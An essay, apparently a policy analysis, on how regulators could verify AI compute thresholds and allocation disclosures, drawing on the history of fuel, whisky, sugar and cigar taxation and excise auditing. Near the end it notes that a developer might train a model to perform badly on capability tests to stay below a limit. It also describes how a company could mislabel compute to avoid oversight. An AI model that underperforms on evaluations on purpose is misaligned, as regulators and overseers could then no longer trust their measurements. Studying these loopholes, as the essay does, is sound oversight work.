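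Training and inference sometimes look different on the hardware, because training involves a backward pass and regular exchanges of updates between chips, whereas inference needs only the forward pass. Kimpson's current monitor could pick out training for this sort of reason. But much of the work that goes into a model is itself inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. These attempts, called rollouts, look much like answers to customers at the chip level.

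Generating rollouts and other training data can account for most of the computation. In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generation accounts for 200 of every 260 operations. A regulator that exempted everything that looked like inference would miss that 77%.

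What compute is used for can also change after the computation is done, whereas diesel's use is fixed once it burns. An AI company can answer a customer in March, store the answer and train on it in September, so a record that was accurate in March is wrong after that. American fuel law handles the equivalent case by charging the tax when somebody puts untaxed diesel into a lorry. A compute law could similarly add the original chip-hours to the training total when the company trains on the output, provided the company had kept a record linking the output to those chip-hours.

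### How VCAD draws the line

In verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), Dean and Larsen classify work by whether it makes models more capable, rather than by whether it is training or inference. Their capabilities category covers anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. It includes experimenting with algorithms, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. Research and development counts as capabilities work by default, unless its effect on capabilities is minimal.

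This avoids the problem with rollouts, but it replaces a question about what the chip did with a question about why.

| Work | Treatment under VCAD | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts for reinforcement learning | Capabilities | They look like ordinary inference |
| Customer answers later used in training | Capabilities, shown separately | The use may come months later |
| Company's own coding agents | Depends on what they are building | One agent may work on a product and a training system in the same day |
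| Testing a model | Depends on the purpose | A safety test may also show how to improve the model |
| Filtering training data | Capabilities | Casper and colleagues would exempt filtering done only to protect society |
| Answers sold to another AI developer | Serving customers | The buyer may be using them for research |

The last row follows from Lifland's point that an auditor checking restrictions on AI research would have to make sure a company wasn't doing that research with its own publicly released models or another company's. The seller could honestly report this work as serving customers, and only the buyer's records would show that it was research.

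Privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Dean and Larsen would log inference transcripts except where a customer has an agreement that the company will not keep its data. For those customers, an auditor would see the account, the model and the number of tokens, but not what the model had been asked to do.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They allow exemptions so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety, and because public access to models spreads both their benefits and knowledge of what they can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development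 if experts cannot agree on what belongs there.

That is sensible, because the exempt categories would be large. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities work gets 20% of compute, while serving customers gets 51% and safeguards and non-capabilities research get 11% each. If a company used one-twentieth of the compute it declared exempt for capabilities work, it would have about 18% more compute for that work than it declared.

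Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification can creep in without explicit deception. For example, researchers who know that the safety budget has spare chips might describe their next project as safety research, and some of them would be partly right.

### What Anthropic reported

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things AI companies should report, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The percentages in the snapshot cover the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

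| Category | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D compute |
|---|---|
| Safety work | About 6% |
| AI-driven research and development | About 12% |

These are shares of research compute, not of all the company's compute. Safety describes the purpose of the work and "AI-driven" describes who led it, so a safety experiment run by an AI agent could belong in both rows. The two figures therefore cannot simply be added, and the remainder does not measure capabilities work.

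Anthropic's IPO filing is the best source for how its compute is split between research and customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. If R&D took 60% to 70% of the total and the July week was typical, safety work used about 4% of Anthropic's compute. Dean and Larsen's example of an ordinary allocation also gives 4% to non-capabilities R&D, though their category may not match Anthropic's.

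Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, making inference 40% of the total. The fall in inference's share to under a third could mean that research grew faster than sales, or that the same chips were classified differently by the company and in the press reports, and an outsider cannot tell which.

Anthropic argued for reporting compute allocation partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is true of total compute, but the 6% figure is a judgement about purpose, which an auditor can check only by looking at projects. Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and to have them monitor figures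 like these.

A regulator could also require a company to classify its compute the same way in its regulatory report and its stock-market filing. Investors like a high gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, so a company has a reason to book compute that is hard to classify as research. Under a limit on capabilities work, it would have a reason to book the same compute as customer service. If both reports had to match, booking research as customer service would lower the gross margin the company reports to investors.

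### Could anything mark compute?

Dye works because it stays in the fuel until someone burns it. An arithmetic operation leaves nothing to mark, so the mark would have to go on something that lasts, such as the model's output.

Developers can watermark text by making a model slightly favour some words over others in a detectable pattern. Researchers at Meta found in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the pattern, even when only 5% of its training data is watermarked. This is the closest equivalent to red dye in a lorry's fuel tank, and it could help to show that one company had trained on another's output. Watermarking is much less useful against a developer that trains on its own model's output, because that developer controls the watermark and can leave it out.

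The other approach is to copy denatured alcohol and build data centres that are unfit for large training runs. Answering customers in text requires very little communication between distant chips. Suppose a site divides its chips into groups of 64, each able to hold the invented 600-billion-parameter model used earlier, and limits each group's outside connection to one gigabit a second. Sending a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would use about 3% of that connection. But training one model across the groups in the usual way would require each group to send out an update for every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.2 trillion bytes, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to send. Ten thousand rounds of updates would take three years.

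A single group could still train a model by itself. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, its 64 chips would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations a year, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

That arithmetic is encouraging, but it is only a calculation. Researchers have also developed training methods that exchange updates hundreds of times less often, which could cut the waiting from three years to a few days, although these methods may not work as well for the largest models. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable. The site could also still generate training data, since that is inference. A design limit could therefore keep large training runs out of a building, but it could not show that the building's work was for customers.

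### Making the company prove the exemption

Without a mark, classification has to rest on records and sampling. Under American fuel law, a farmer who buys undyed diesel pays the tax and can claim it back by showing that he used the fuel for farming, but he loses the refund if his records are poor.

A compute regulator could likewise treat all the busy chip-hours at a developer's sites as covered by the rule and subtract only what the developer could prove was exempt. Customer inference should be the easiest to prove, because paying customers have their own bills and an auditor could ask a sample of them to confirm their usage. The auditor would need the company's logs to check usage by free users, who have no bills.

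An auditor checking internal research has no outside customer to ask, so they would depend on samples such as the 30 projects in Dean and Larsen's report, which are drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute declared as non-capabilities work was mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%, but a new sample every two weeks would soon include one.

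These odds hold only if the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project. A roadside inspector only has to spot red dye in the fuel, but this auditor has to understand AI research well enough to disagree with the people who do it. A short description from the company will not be enough, so the auditor should be able to read the code and question the researchers. If the purpose is still unclear, the company should lose the deduction, as the farmer does.

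## Redesigning the product to fall under the threshold

A company that records research as customer service has made a false statement, which an auditor with enough access can find. But a producer can also pay less tax by changing the product until it belongs in a lower-taxed class. An auditor would then find only correct meters and forms. Lowland Scottish distillers did this for almost thirty years.

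### Taxing the still instead of the spirit

From 1786, Lowland distillers paid a yearly licence duty of 30 shillings per gallon of still capacity. *Distillation*, an article in the 1823 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, explains that an excise officer only had to gauge the still, collect the money and visit occasionally to check that nobody had swapped in a bigger one. The distiller had no reason to hide any spirit because the amount he made did not affect his bill.

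Officials set the rate by assuming that a distiller would fill, boil and empty his still once every 24 hours. According to Glen, they expected the duty to come to about 6d (six old pence, or half a shilling) on each gallon of spirit. They must therefore have expected each gallon of still capacity to produce about 60 gallons of spirit a year.

A distiller who ran his still twice as often paid half as much duty per gallon of spirit. In about 1788, John and William Sligo of Leith made their still wide and shallow, so that more of the liquid was close to the fire. They could then empty it in a few hours and run it many times as often. They kept this secret for about a year before other distillers copied them.

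Later versions were even shallower, some only three or four inches deep. Middleton (2019), in *Mothers of Scottish Invention*, describes other changes that fast distilling needed, such as rotating chains to stop the liquid burning onto the copper and soap to keep the foam down. He thinks fewer than a dozen Lowland distillers could afford it all.

### How fast the stills ran

Popular histories give different speeds. The Courier gives eight minutes as one distillery's best time, while Middleton says the Kennetpans distillery was emptying a still every three minutes by 1803. kennetpans.info's *1786 Wash Act* reports that the Treasury complained of more than forty runs a week, and that the Canonmills distillery could do as many in 12 hours.

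Most of the disagreement disappears once the figures are in order of date.

| Date | Time for one run | Runs in 24 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1786 | 24 hours | 1 | Excise assumption |
| Before 1788 | About 6 hours | 4 | Kilbagie distillery, in a parish report cited by Glen |
| 1790s | About 1 hour | 25 | Allegation in a parish report cited by Glen |
| 1798–99 | Under 5 minutes | Over 288 | An eight-gallon still, in the parliamentary inquiry |
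| After the 1799 report | 8 minutes | 180 | Assumption behind the new licence duty |
| 1815 | 2½ minutes (40 gallons) to 3½ minutes (80 gallons) | 411 to 576 | *Distillation* |

The Courier's figure of eight minutes is probably the one Parliament assumed after the inquiry, which had already heard of a still that worked faster than that. The figure of three minutes at Kennetpans in 1803 is plausible. The Canonmills figure implies 18 minutes a run, which looks too fast for the 1780s if the Sligos' first shallow stills took a few hours.

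These are also record speeds, and nobody kept them up all year. Glen cites an estimate from about 1800 that four distilleries in Fife, with a combined still capacity of only 214 gallons, made just over 200,000 gallons of spirit a year. That is about 960 gallons per gallon of capacity, or 16 times what officials had assumed in 1786. Annual output is a much better measure of the avoidance than record speeds, although this estimate was calculated from the grain the distilleries used rather than from measured spirit.

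### Chasing the distillers with higher rates

Parliament responded by raising the duty. Dietz (1997), in *The Politics of Whisky*, lists the Acts that took it to £9, £18 and £54, and then doubled it to £108 after the inquiry. Glen gives the same figures up to £54. (kennetpans.info puts the first rate at £2 10s, but Glen and Middleton both give 30 shillings.)

The table converts each rate into duty per gallon of spirit for two distillers. One makes 60 gallons a year per gallon of still capacity, as officials originally expected, and the other makes 960, as the Fife distilleries did. A pound was 20 shillings (s), and a shilling was 12 pence (d).

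| From | Yearly duty per gallon of still | Slow distiller pays, per gallon of spirit | Fast distiller pays, per gallon of spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1786 | £1 10s | 6d | Under ½d |
| 1788 | £3 | 1s | ¾d |
| 1793 | £9 | 3s | 2¼d |
| 1795 | £18 | 6s | 4½d |
| 1797 | £54 | 18s | 1s 1½d |
| After the 1799 report | £108 | 36s | 2s 3d |

Legal whisky sold for about 7 shillings a gallon. By 1795, a slow distiller would have owed nearly the whole price of his whisky in duty, and two years later he would have owed more than twice the price. The duty increases were a reasonable attempt to recover lost revenue, but they forced every distiller who had not yet rebuilt his still to rebuild it or close.

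The committee that reported in 1799 recommended keeping the licence, which guaranteed a known sum, and adding a running account of what each distiller produced. Parliament then charged extra duty on output above or below what it expected from the still. This weakened the reward for speed without removing it.

Glen gives conflicting dates for the end of the system, including 1799, 1802 and 1814. The earlier dates probably refer to these partial reforms. An Act of 1814 replaced the licence duty with charges on the wort (the liquid before fermentation) and the spirit, and *Distillation* and Middleton both say the duty ended in 1815.

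Fast distilling wasted a great deal of fuel, and *Distillation* explains that distillers no longer needed it once the duty changed. It is less clear whether it also spoiled the whisky. Glen thinks it did. *Distillation* calls that idea absurd, citing first-hand experience of fast-distilled spirit as good as the best Highland whisky, and blames bad whisky on wort that was too strong and made largely from unmalted grain.

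If he was right, tax rules were still partly responsible. Distillers used unmalted grain because malt carried its own duty, and some cut malt to a fifth or even a tenth of the mixture. Parliament's new system removed one reason to redesign the process but created another, because it assumed a minimum yield from each 100 gallons of wort, which pushed distillers to make the wort stronger. The 1823 Act, which charged duty on actual output, worked better.

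### Dark sugar and heavy cigars

Customs officers once used colour to judge the quality of sugar, because refining removes the dark molasses. In the 1870s the United States charged less duty on darker sugar, and officers judged the colour by comparing the sugar with numbered samples known as the Dutch standard. Producers in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, made sugar that was dark but unusually pure, and importers paid the lower rate on it.

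The customs service wanted to tax sugar by its actual strength. In *Merritt v. Welsh*, from its October 1881 term, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had chosen colour as the test, and that importers could bring in sugar made to meet that test as long as they concealed nothing. In 1883 Congress moved most raw sugar to a test with the polariscope, which measures sugar content by how much a solution rotates polarised light. Producers could no longer lower the duty on that sugar by changing its colour alone.

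American tobacco companies found a similar loophole in 2009, when Congress raised the tax on roll-your-own tobacco from $1.10 to $24.78 a pound but the tax on pipe tobacco only to $2.83. The legal difference between the two depended largely on packaging and labelling. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2012 that monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds in January 2009 to over 3 million in September 2011, while monthly sales of roll-your-own fell from about 2 million pounds to 315,000.

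Cigar manufacturers reduced their tax by actually changing the product, though they only added a little weight. Cigars counted as small if a thousand of them weighed no more than three pounds, and the tax on these was about 5 cents each. The tax on heavier cigars was 52.75% of the manufacturer's price, or only 2.6 cents on a cigar that sold for 5 cents. Monthly sales of large cigars rose from 411 million to over a billion, while sales of small ones fell from about 430 million to 60 million.

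GAO estimated that the two shifts had cost the government between $615 million and $1.1 billion by September 2011, and later put the loss at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. The ranges are wide because GAO had to estimate how much people would have bought at the higher tax. Congress had still not closed the gap after nine years, even though it was plainly visible in the sales figures.

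### Taxing one attribute of a product

Yoram Barzel gave a general explanation in *An Alternative Approach to the Analysis of Taxation* (1976). A product is a bundle of attributes, and a tax law can name only a few of them. The tax makes the named attributes more expensive, so producers use less of them and more of the others. Cigarettes were his main example. If every cigarette carries the same tax, whatever its length or quality, producers profit by selling fewer but better ones, and the price can rise by more than the tax. Economists later disagreed about whether American cigarette prices behaved this way, but the stills and cigars fit his argument well.

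For an AI model, the law names training operations. As a simplification, suppose that a model's capability depends on effective compute:

effective compute = training operations × algorithmic efficiency

The law counts only the first term on the right. A developer who wants to stay below 10^26 operations without losing capability can work on the second term by using better algorithms or cleaner data. The developer can also let the model do more computation when answering each question, which does not count as training. As explained earlier, the European Commission does not count the training of a "teacher" model, so a developer could also shift more of the work to the teacher.

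However, a threshold gives fewer developers a reason to do this than a tax does. Every distiller gained from running his still a little faster, but a developer planning a run of 10^27 operations would have to cut it by 90% to escape an American threshold of 10^26. Avoiding some reports would hardly justify that. The temptation is strongest for a developer planning a run just above the threshold, at about 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

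Even then, the company may gain little. Under California's law, a company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and it remains one even if its next model falls below the threshold. It avoids only the duties that would have applied to that next model.

If developers were avoiding the threshold, there should be an unusual number of models just below it and a gap just above. A regulator could look for this pattern if it had compute figures for enough models. The American state laws do not yet require developers to provide these figures, so nobody outside the companies can run the test.

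### What Anthropic's figures show

The best public evidence on where models fall is Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wrote that many of the models were far below 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

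The disclosure led at least one outsider to revise an estimate. The LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov told backslashN in a reply that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the original training of the Opus 4 series, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, but now thought the equivalent of 25,000 was more likely. He had worked backwards partly from prices and profit margins, so he had to guess the model's size and how efficiently the chips ran.

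Training a model with fewer operations saves money under any law, whereas the Scottish distillers' shallow still made sense only because of the duty. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for half a year, so it had a strong reason to look for more efficient methods even without a legal threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan's figures therefore don't by themselves show that developers kept capable models just under the threshold to avoid the law.

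The figures also do not suggest that Anthropic was keeping every model below the threshold. Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models may have used more, as Vladimir_Nesov pointed out. Kaplan's statement covers only released models, and 机器之心 counts three stronger internal ones on Anthropic's charts.

There is good evidence that a threshold of 10^26 now misses some very capable models. This is a problem for the law whatever the developer's motives, and there is no public evidence of avoidance here.

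### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. Individual tests are a poor guide over several years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test, α how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Once every model has a value of C, it is possible to ask how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The answer was about six times less each year.

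Over two years, that is a factor of 36. A developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

operations, which is below even the European threshold. Alternatively, it could stay just under 10^26 and train a model that would need 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. The older estimate mentioned near the beginning, equivalent to a doubling every nine months, gives a factor of only about 6.3 over two years. The same capability would then take 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

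Both calculations assume that efficiency gains are the same for large and small runs, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help larger training runs more. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Shrinking a run by a factor of 36 could lose some of the gains, so the true figure after two years could be well above 2.8 × 10^24.

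Developers may also train newer models more directly for the tests, which would exaggerate progress. But if outside estimates of recent models' compute were too high, those models were more efficient than they seemed, and sixfold could be too low. Even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold badly out of date within a few years.

### Lowering the threshold

A legislature could lower the threshold on a schedule. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, but if progress is sixfold a year, a single tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of it. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year, though the legislature still has to act on them. If the threshold changes, the law should apply the figure in force when a training run started. Otherwise a developer could become subject to the law halfway through the run.

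But lower thresholds cover more companies. At the rental price used earlier, 2.8 × 10^24 operations would cost about $4 million, which many start-ups can afford. Hardware is also getting cheaper, so the number of models above any fixed threshold is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. These forecasts may be too high if they relied on the sort of compute estimates that Kaplan says were inflated. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time, the opposite of what Anthropic concludes from the same sort of growth.

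Both arguments are correct, because a fixed threshold can cover too many ordinary models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold suits a law like California's, which aims to cover the most advanced models. It would work poorly for catching models that can do a particular kind of harm, because the law would exempt more capable models each year.

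### Counting the company's total

Another option is to apply the law to companies rather than models. A developer that trains ten models a year with 5 × 10^25 operations each never crosses 10^26 on a single model, but uses 5 × 10^26 in total. A threshold for a company's yearly research and training compute would cover this developer. The company could not escape the law by trimming one run, and a regulator would have fewer arguments about which experiments belong to which model.

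California and New York already use company revenue to identify large developers, but only among those that have crossed the compute threshold. Revenue alone would cover many firms that do no frontier research. A company's total compute would be a better measure, but it would need rules for affiliates and partners, since a company could otherwise divide its research among them. A threshold based on total compute would also become outdated as algorithms improve, and it would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

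### Measuring the model instead

The sugar case suggests measuring what the law is meant to control. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main training run. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

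Kaplan welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. Developers can also shift the loss by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. The third drawback, which is almost exactly Barzel's argument, is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

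oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives some of Kaplan's figures. The right-hand column is a general index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training a model to a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Counting operations is better in this respect because the total includes reinforcement learning. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers themselves.

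Capability tests come closer to the real concern, but they are getting harder to run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. People have to spend days on each new test of that kind to provide a comparison. A single index can also hide a particular strength. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A model could therefore stay below a general capability limit and still be very good at the specific task that worried a regulator.

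A developer can also influence the result, for example by training a model to do badly on the test, much as an American distiller had reason to make his plant look slow on the day of the capacity survey.

The most promising approach is probably to set thresholds on several measures and apply the law if a developer exceeds any one of them, as British officers charged duty on the highest of three estimates. A developer that trained with fewer operations would still be covered if it had a strong test result or a large company total. This would cover some harmless models, so the first requirement should be light, such as filing a short report. Compute should remain one of the measures because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

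## Inspectors, auditors and corruption

A company that wants a false figure may find it easier to bribe the inspector who takes the measurements than to fool him. By the 1780s the British excise employed almost 5,000 people, most of them scattered around the country, so it had to watch its own officers as well as the brewers.

### How the British excise checked its officers

In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), a history of how Britain paid for its eighteenth-century wars, John Brewer describes the precautions the British excise took with its officers. A recruit had to learn decimal arithmetic and the slide rule, train alongside a working officer and pass an examination in gauging. He also needed guarantors who would pay if he misbehaved. The excise then regularly moved him between districts (the "remove"), because an officer who settled among brewers might start doing them favours.

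An officer wrote down each measurement during his visit and left a copy with the trader. He also kept a journal of where he went and when. His supervisor could turn up unannounced, measure the same vats and compare the results with both records. The supervisor kept a diary too, which he sent to the head office in London.

Re-measuring even a small share of the entries made regular cheating dangerous. If a supervisor checked one entry in twenty at random, an officer had a 95% chance of getting away with one false entry but only about an 8% chance of getting away with 50. The supervisor had to arrive soon after the officer because beer does not stay in the same vat for long.

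Thomas Paine, later a revolutionary writer, lost his excise post in Lincolnshire in 1765 for recording inspections he had not made. He seems to have been lazy or overworked rather than corrupt, but either way the traders went unchecked. After he was reinstated, he wrote *The Case of the Officers of Excise* (1772), which argued that low pay tempted officers to take bribes. The salary was £50 a year, and he calculated that an officer who had to keep a horse might have only about £32 left after expenses. He was writing on behalf of fellow officers who wanted a raise, but the argument is still reasonable.

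### The Whiskey Ring

American distilleries in the 1870s had gaugers, storekeepers and supervisors, but in St. Louis the supervisor of internal revenue, John McDonald, helped run a tax fraud.

The tax on spirits was 70 cents a gallon from 1872. Distillers in the Whiskey Ring reported only part of their output, and the officials at the distillery certified the false figure. The distillers kept roughly half of the unpaid tax and gave the rest to the officials, so each side made about $350 on 1,000 unreported gallons. Two officials had to be present when spirit left the cistern room, but this rule didn't stop the fraud because the ring paid both officials and their boss.

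Inspectors from Washington found little because the ring had friends there who warned it of inspections. In early 1875 President Grant ordered the supervisors to swap districts, much like a British remove, but he suspended the order after members of the ring lobbied against it. He had also heard a more respectable argument, that announcing a transfer would give the guilty time to hide evidence and a surprise inspection would work better.

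Benjamin Bristow, who became Treasury Secretary in 1874, therefore went outside the revenue service. He hired Myron Colony, a commercial journalist in St. Louis who already compiled trade statistics and so could collect records of whiskey shipments by rail and river without attracting attention. The records showed that far more whiskey had left the city than had been taxed. Railways and steamboat companies counted barrels to charge for carrying them, and they had no share in the fraud. The totals did not show which distillers had cheated, so investigators also had to watch individual distilleries and examine their books.

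On 10 May 1875, Treasury agents raided distilleries and other whiskey businesses in St. Louis, Chicago and Milwaukee. By the usual count, prosecutors indicted 238 people and convicted 110, including McDonald, and the government recovered more than $3 million. A jury acquitted Orville Babcock, Grant's private secretary, after Grant testified for him. McDonald later published a memoir accusing Grant of knowing about the ring, but his conviction and his financial interest in the book make him an unreliable source.

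A second official provides little check on the first if both answer to the same corrupt supervisor. A compute regulator should therefore keep the staff who compare cloud providers' records with developers' declarations separate from the staff who inspect the data centres.

### From resident officers to audit

GAO's *Alcohol and Tobacco Excise Taxes* (1977) traces the requirement to keep government officers at distilleries to 1866, when tax evasion was rampant, and concludes that the need had passed. GAO staff watched government inspections at 13 alcohol and tobacco sites and found that the inspectors looked only at production and its records. They didn't check the companies' financial records, which would have given better assurance that the companies had paid the right tax. GAO thought the government could protect tax revenue better with fewer people.

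In 1979, Congress changed the law to leave government locks and on-site supervision to the Treasury Secretary's discretion from January 1980, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Officers kept their right to enter at any hour.

Distillers now do most of the measuring themselves, and auditors check whether their records agree. TTB's *Common Compliance and Tax Issues Found During Distilled Spirits Plant (DSP) Audits* describes the process. A distiller records each operation by the end of the next business day and totals the records in monthly reports. Every quarter, the distiller takes an inventory of the spirits in storage tanks and signs it under penalty of perjury. When untaxed spirit moves between plants, both plants record the transfer, and the receiving plant measures any bulk spirit again.

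Most of the problems on TTB's list are clerical, such as unsigned inventories, blank fields and arithmetic mistakes. But auditors also find distillers who removed more spirit than they reported, and daily records that don't add up to the monthly totals. These discrepancies could be honest mistakes or fraud, and an auditor would have to trace the spirit through the other records to find out.

### Did revenue suffer?

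GAO looked at the new system again in 1991, when the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF) ran it. In *Activities of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms*, Posner (1991) told a House subcommittee that "neither we nor BATF know" whether weaker inspection had affected compliance or revenue.

In fiscal year 1990, inspectors examined returns covering $841 million of alcohol tax and found another $1.8 million due, or 0.2%. BATF officials believed that compliance was about 99%, largely because their inspectors found so little. Posner pointed out that the inspectors might also have found little because they did not know enough accounting. If 1% of the total tax due really was missing, those returns were short by about $8.5 million, and the inspectors found about a fifth of that.

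GAO (1991) reports that BATF had hired auditors to check taxes, but that the roughly 40 in the field now spent almost all their time helping to investigate arson. That left the tax checks to inspectors, whom BATF hired without requiring any training in accounting. Only 29% of them had the 12 hours of college credit in accounting that GAO recommended. Officials at one brewery said the inspectors did not understand terms such as "finished goods".

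BATF spent about 94,000 hours on tax inspections of alcohol producers in 1988 but only 67,000 in 1990, partly because it had taken over an annual tax on businesses that sold alcohol, tobacco or firearms and more than quadrupled inspections for that tax in a year. The annual tax raised $130 million in 1990, while the alcohol excise raised $5.8 billion. Moving staff from the alcohol excise to the smaller tax seems hard to justify unless the missing payments were much easier to find.

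Better instructions were an easy way to improve inspections. Posner compared the plans for two winery inspections. One required the inspector to verify the taxable removals, using a statistical sample if practical. The other listed seven steps for the same job, including comparing several sets of records with each other. GAO reported that BATF had issued standard plans for breweries, distilleries, wineries and tobacco plants by July 1992. BATF rejected the accounting requirement, however, saying its own training courses were enough.

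Auditors were also much better at checking the quantity of alcohol than its source. Distillers could claim a tax credit for alcohol from wine or flavourings, which cost the government about $90 million a year. GAO's *Alcohol Excise Taxes*, from 1990, explains that BATF generally could not verify these claims without an extensive investigation. Two bottles with the same amount of alcohol could be taxed differently because of their ingredients, so measuring the finished drink was not enough to determine the tax. An auditor would have a similar problem deciding whether a block of chip-hours was used for safety research.

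### What had to be true for audit to work

There is no evidence that American distillers returned to the frauds of the 1870s after the resident officers left, although nobody measured evasion well enough to rule out smaller frauds. Several features of the industry probably helped prevent large-scale fraud.

Distillers already kept financial records for lenders, shareholders, customers and others. A distiller who left a thousand cases out of his tax return also had to hide the sale from his accountants or persuade them to help. He had a valuable permit and brand to lose. Whiskey can stay in a warehouse for years, so his stock was still there when the auditor arrived. Everyone also agreed on what a proof gallon was.

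Leading AI developers are also large companies with auditable accounts and a lot to lose. But an operation on a chip leaves no physical product, such as a barrel, so if nobody recorded it at the time, an auditor who arrives six months later may have nothing to count. A developer's sales don't show how much training it did either, and developers and regulators still disagree about what a training operation is.

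Audits could work for compute only if something protects the logs between visits. The developer could send the regulator a hash of each day's log. This would expose later changes but not a log that was false from the start, so the regulator would still need meters or a cloud provider's records for comparison.

### Illinois's audit rule

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have technical expertise in AI safety, and assess the company's internal controls and compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied".

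According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. Illinois might still obtain the report through an investigation or a court case, but it would first need a reason to seek it.

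The law also has a gap at the compute threshold. Only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, and a company does not count as one if it wrongly calculates that its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. The companies whose calculations most need checking could therefore avoid the audit. An easy fix would be to require a much smaller audit, covering only the compute total, for any company with a model above, say, a third of the threshold.

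California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors but do not require an audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues advise California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. They see verification as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since acting too early may lead officials to choose the wrong policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. This is a good reason to begin auditing compute before a limit depends on the results. Companies have less reason to cheat during a trial period, and auditors will make most of their beginners' mistakes then.

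### METR inside Anthropic

Oversight of distilleries moved from resident officers to visiting auditors, but AI companies have started to invite resident evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks.

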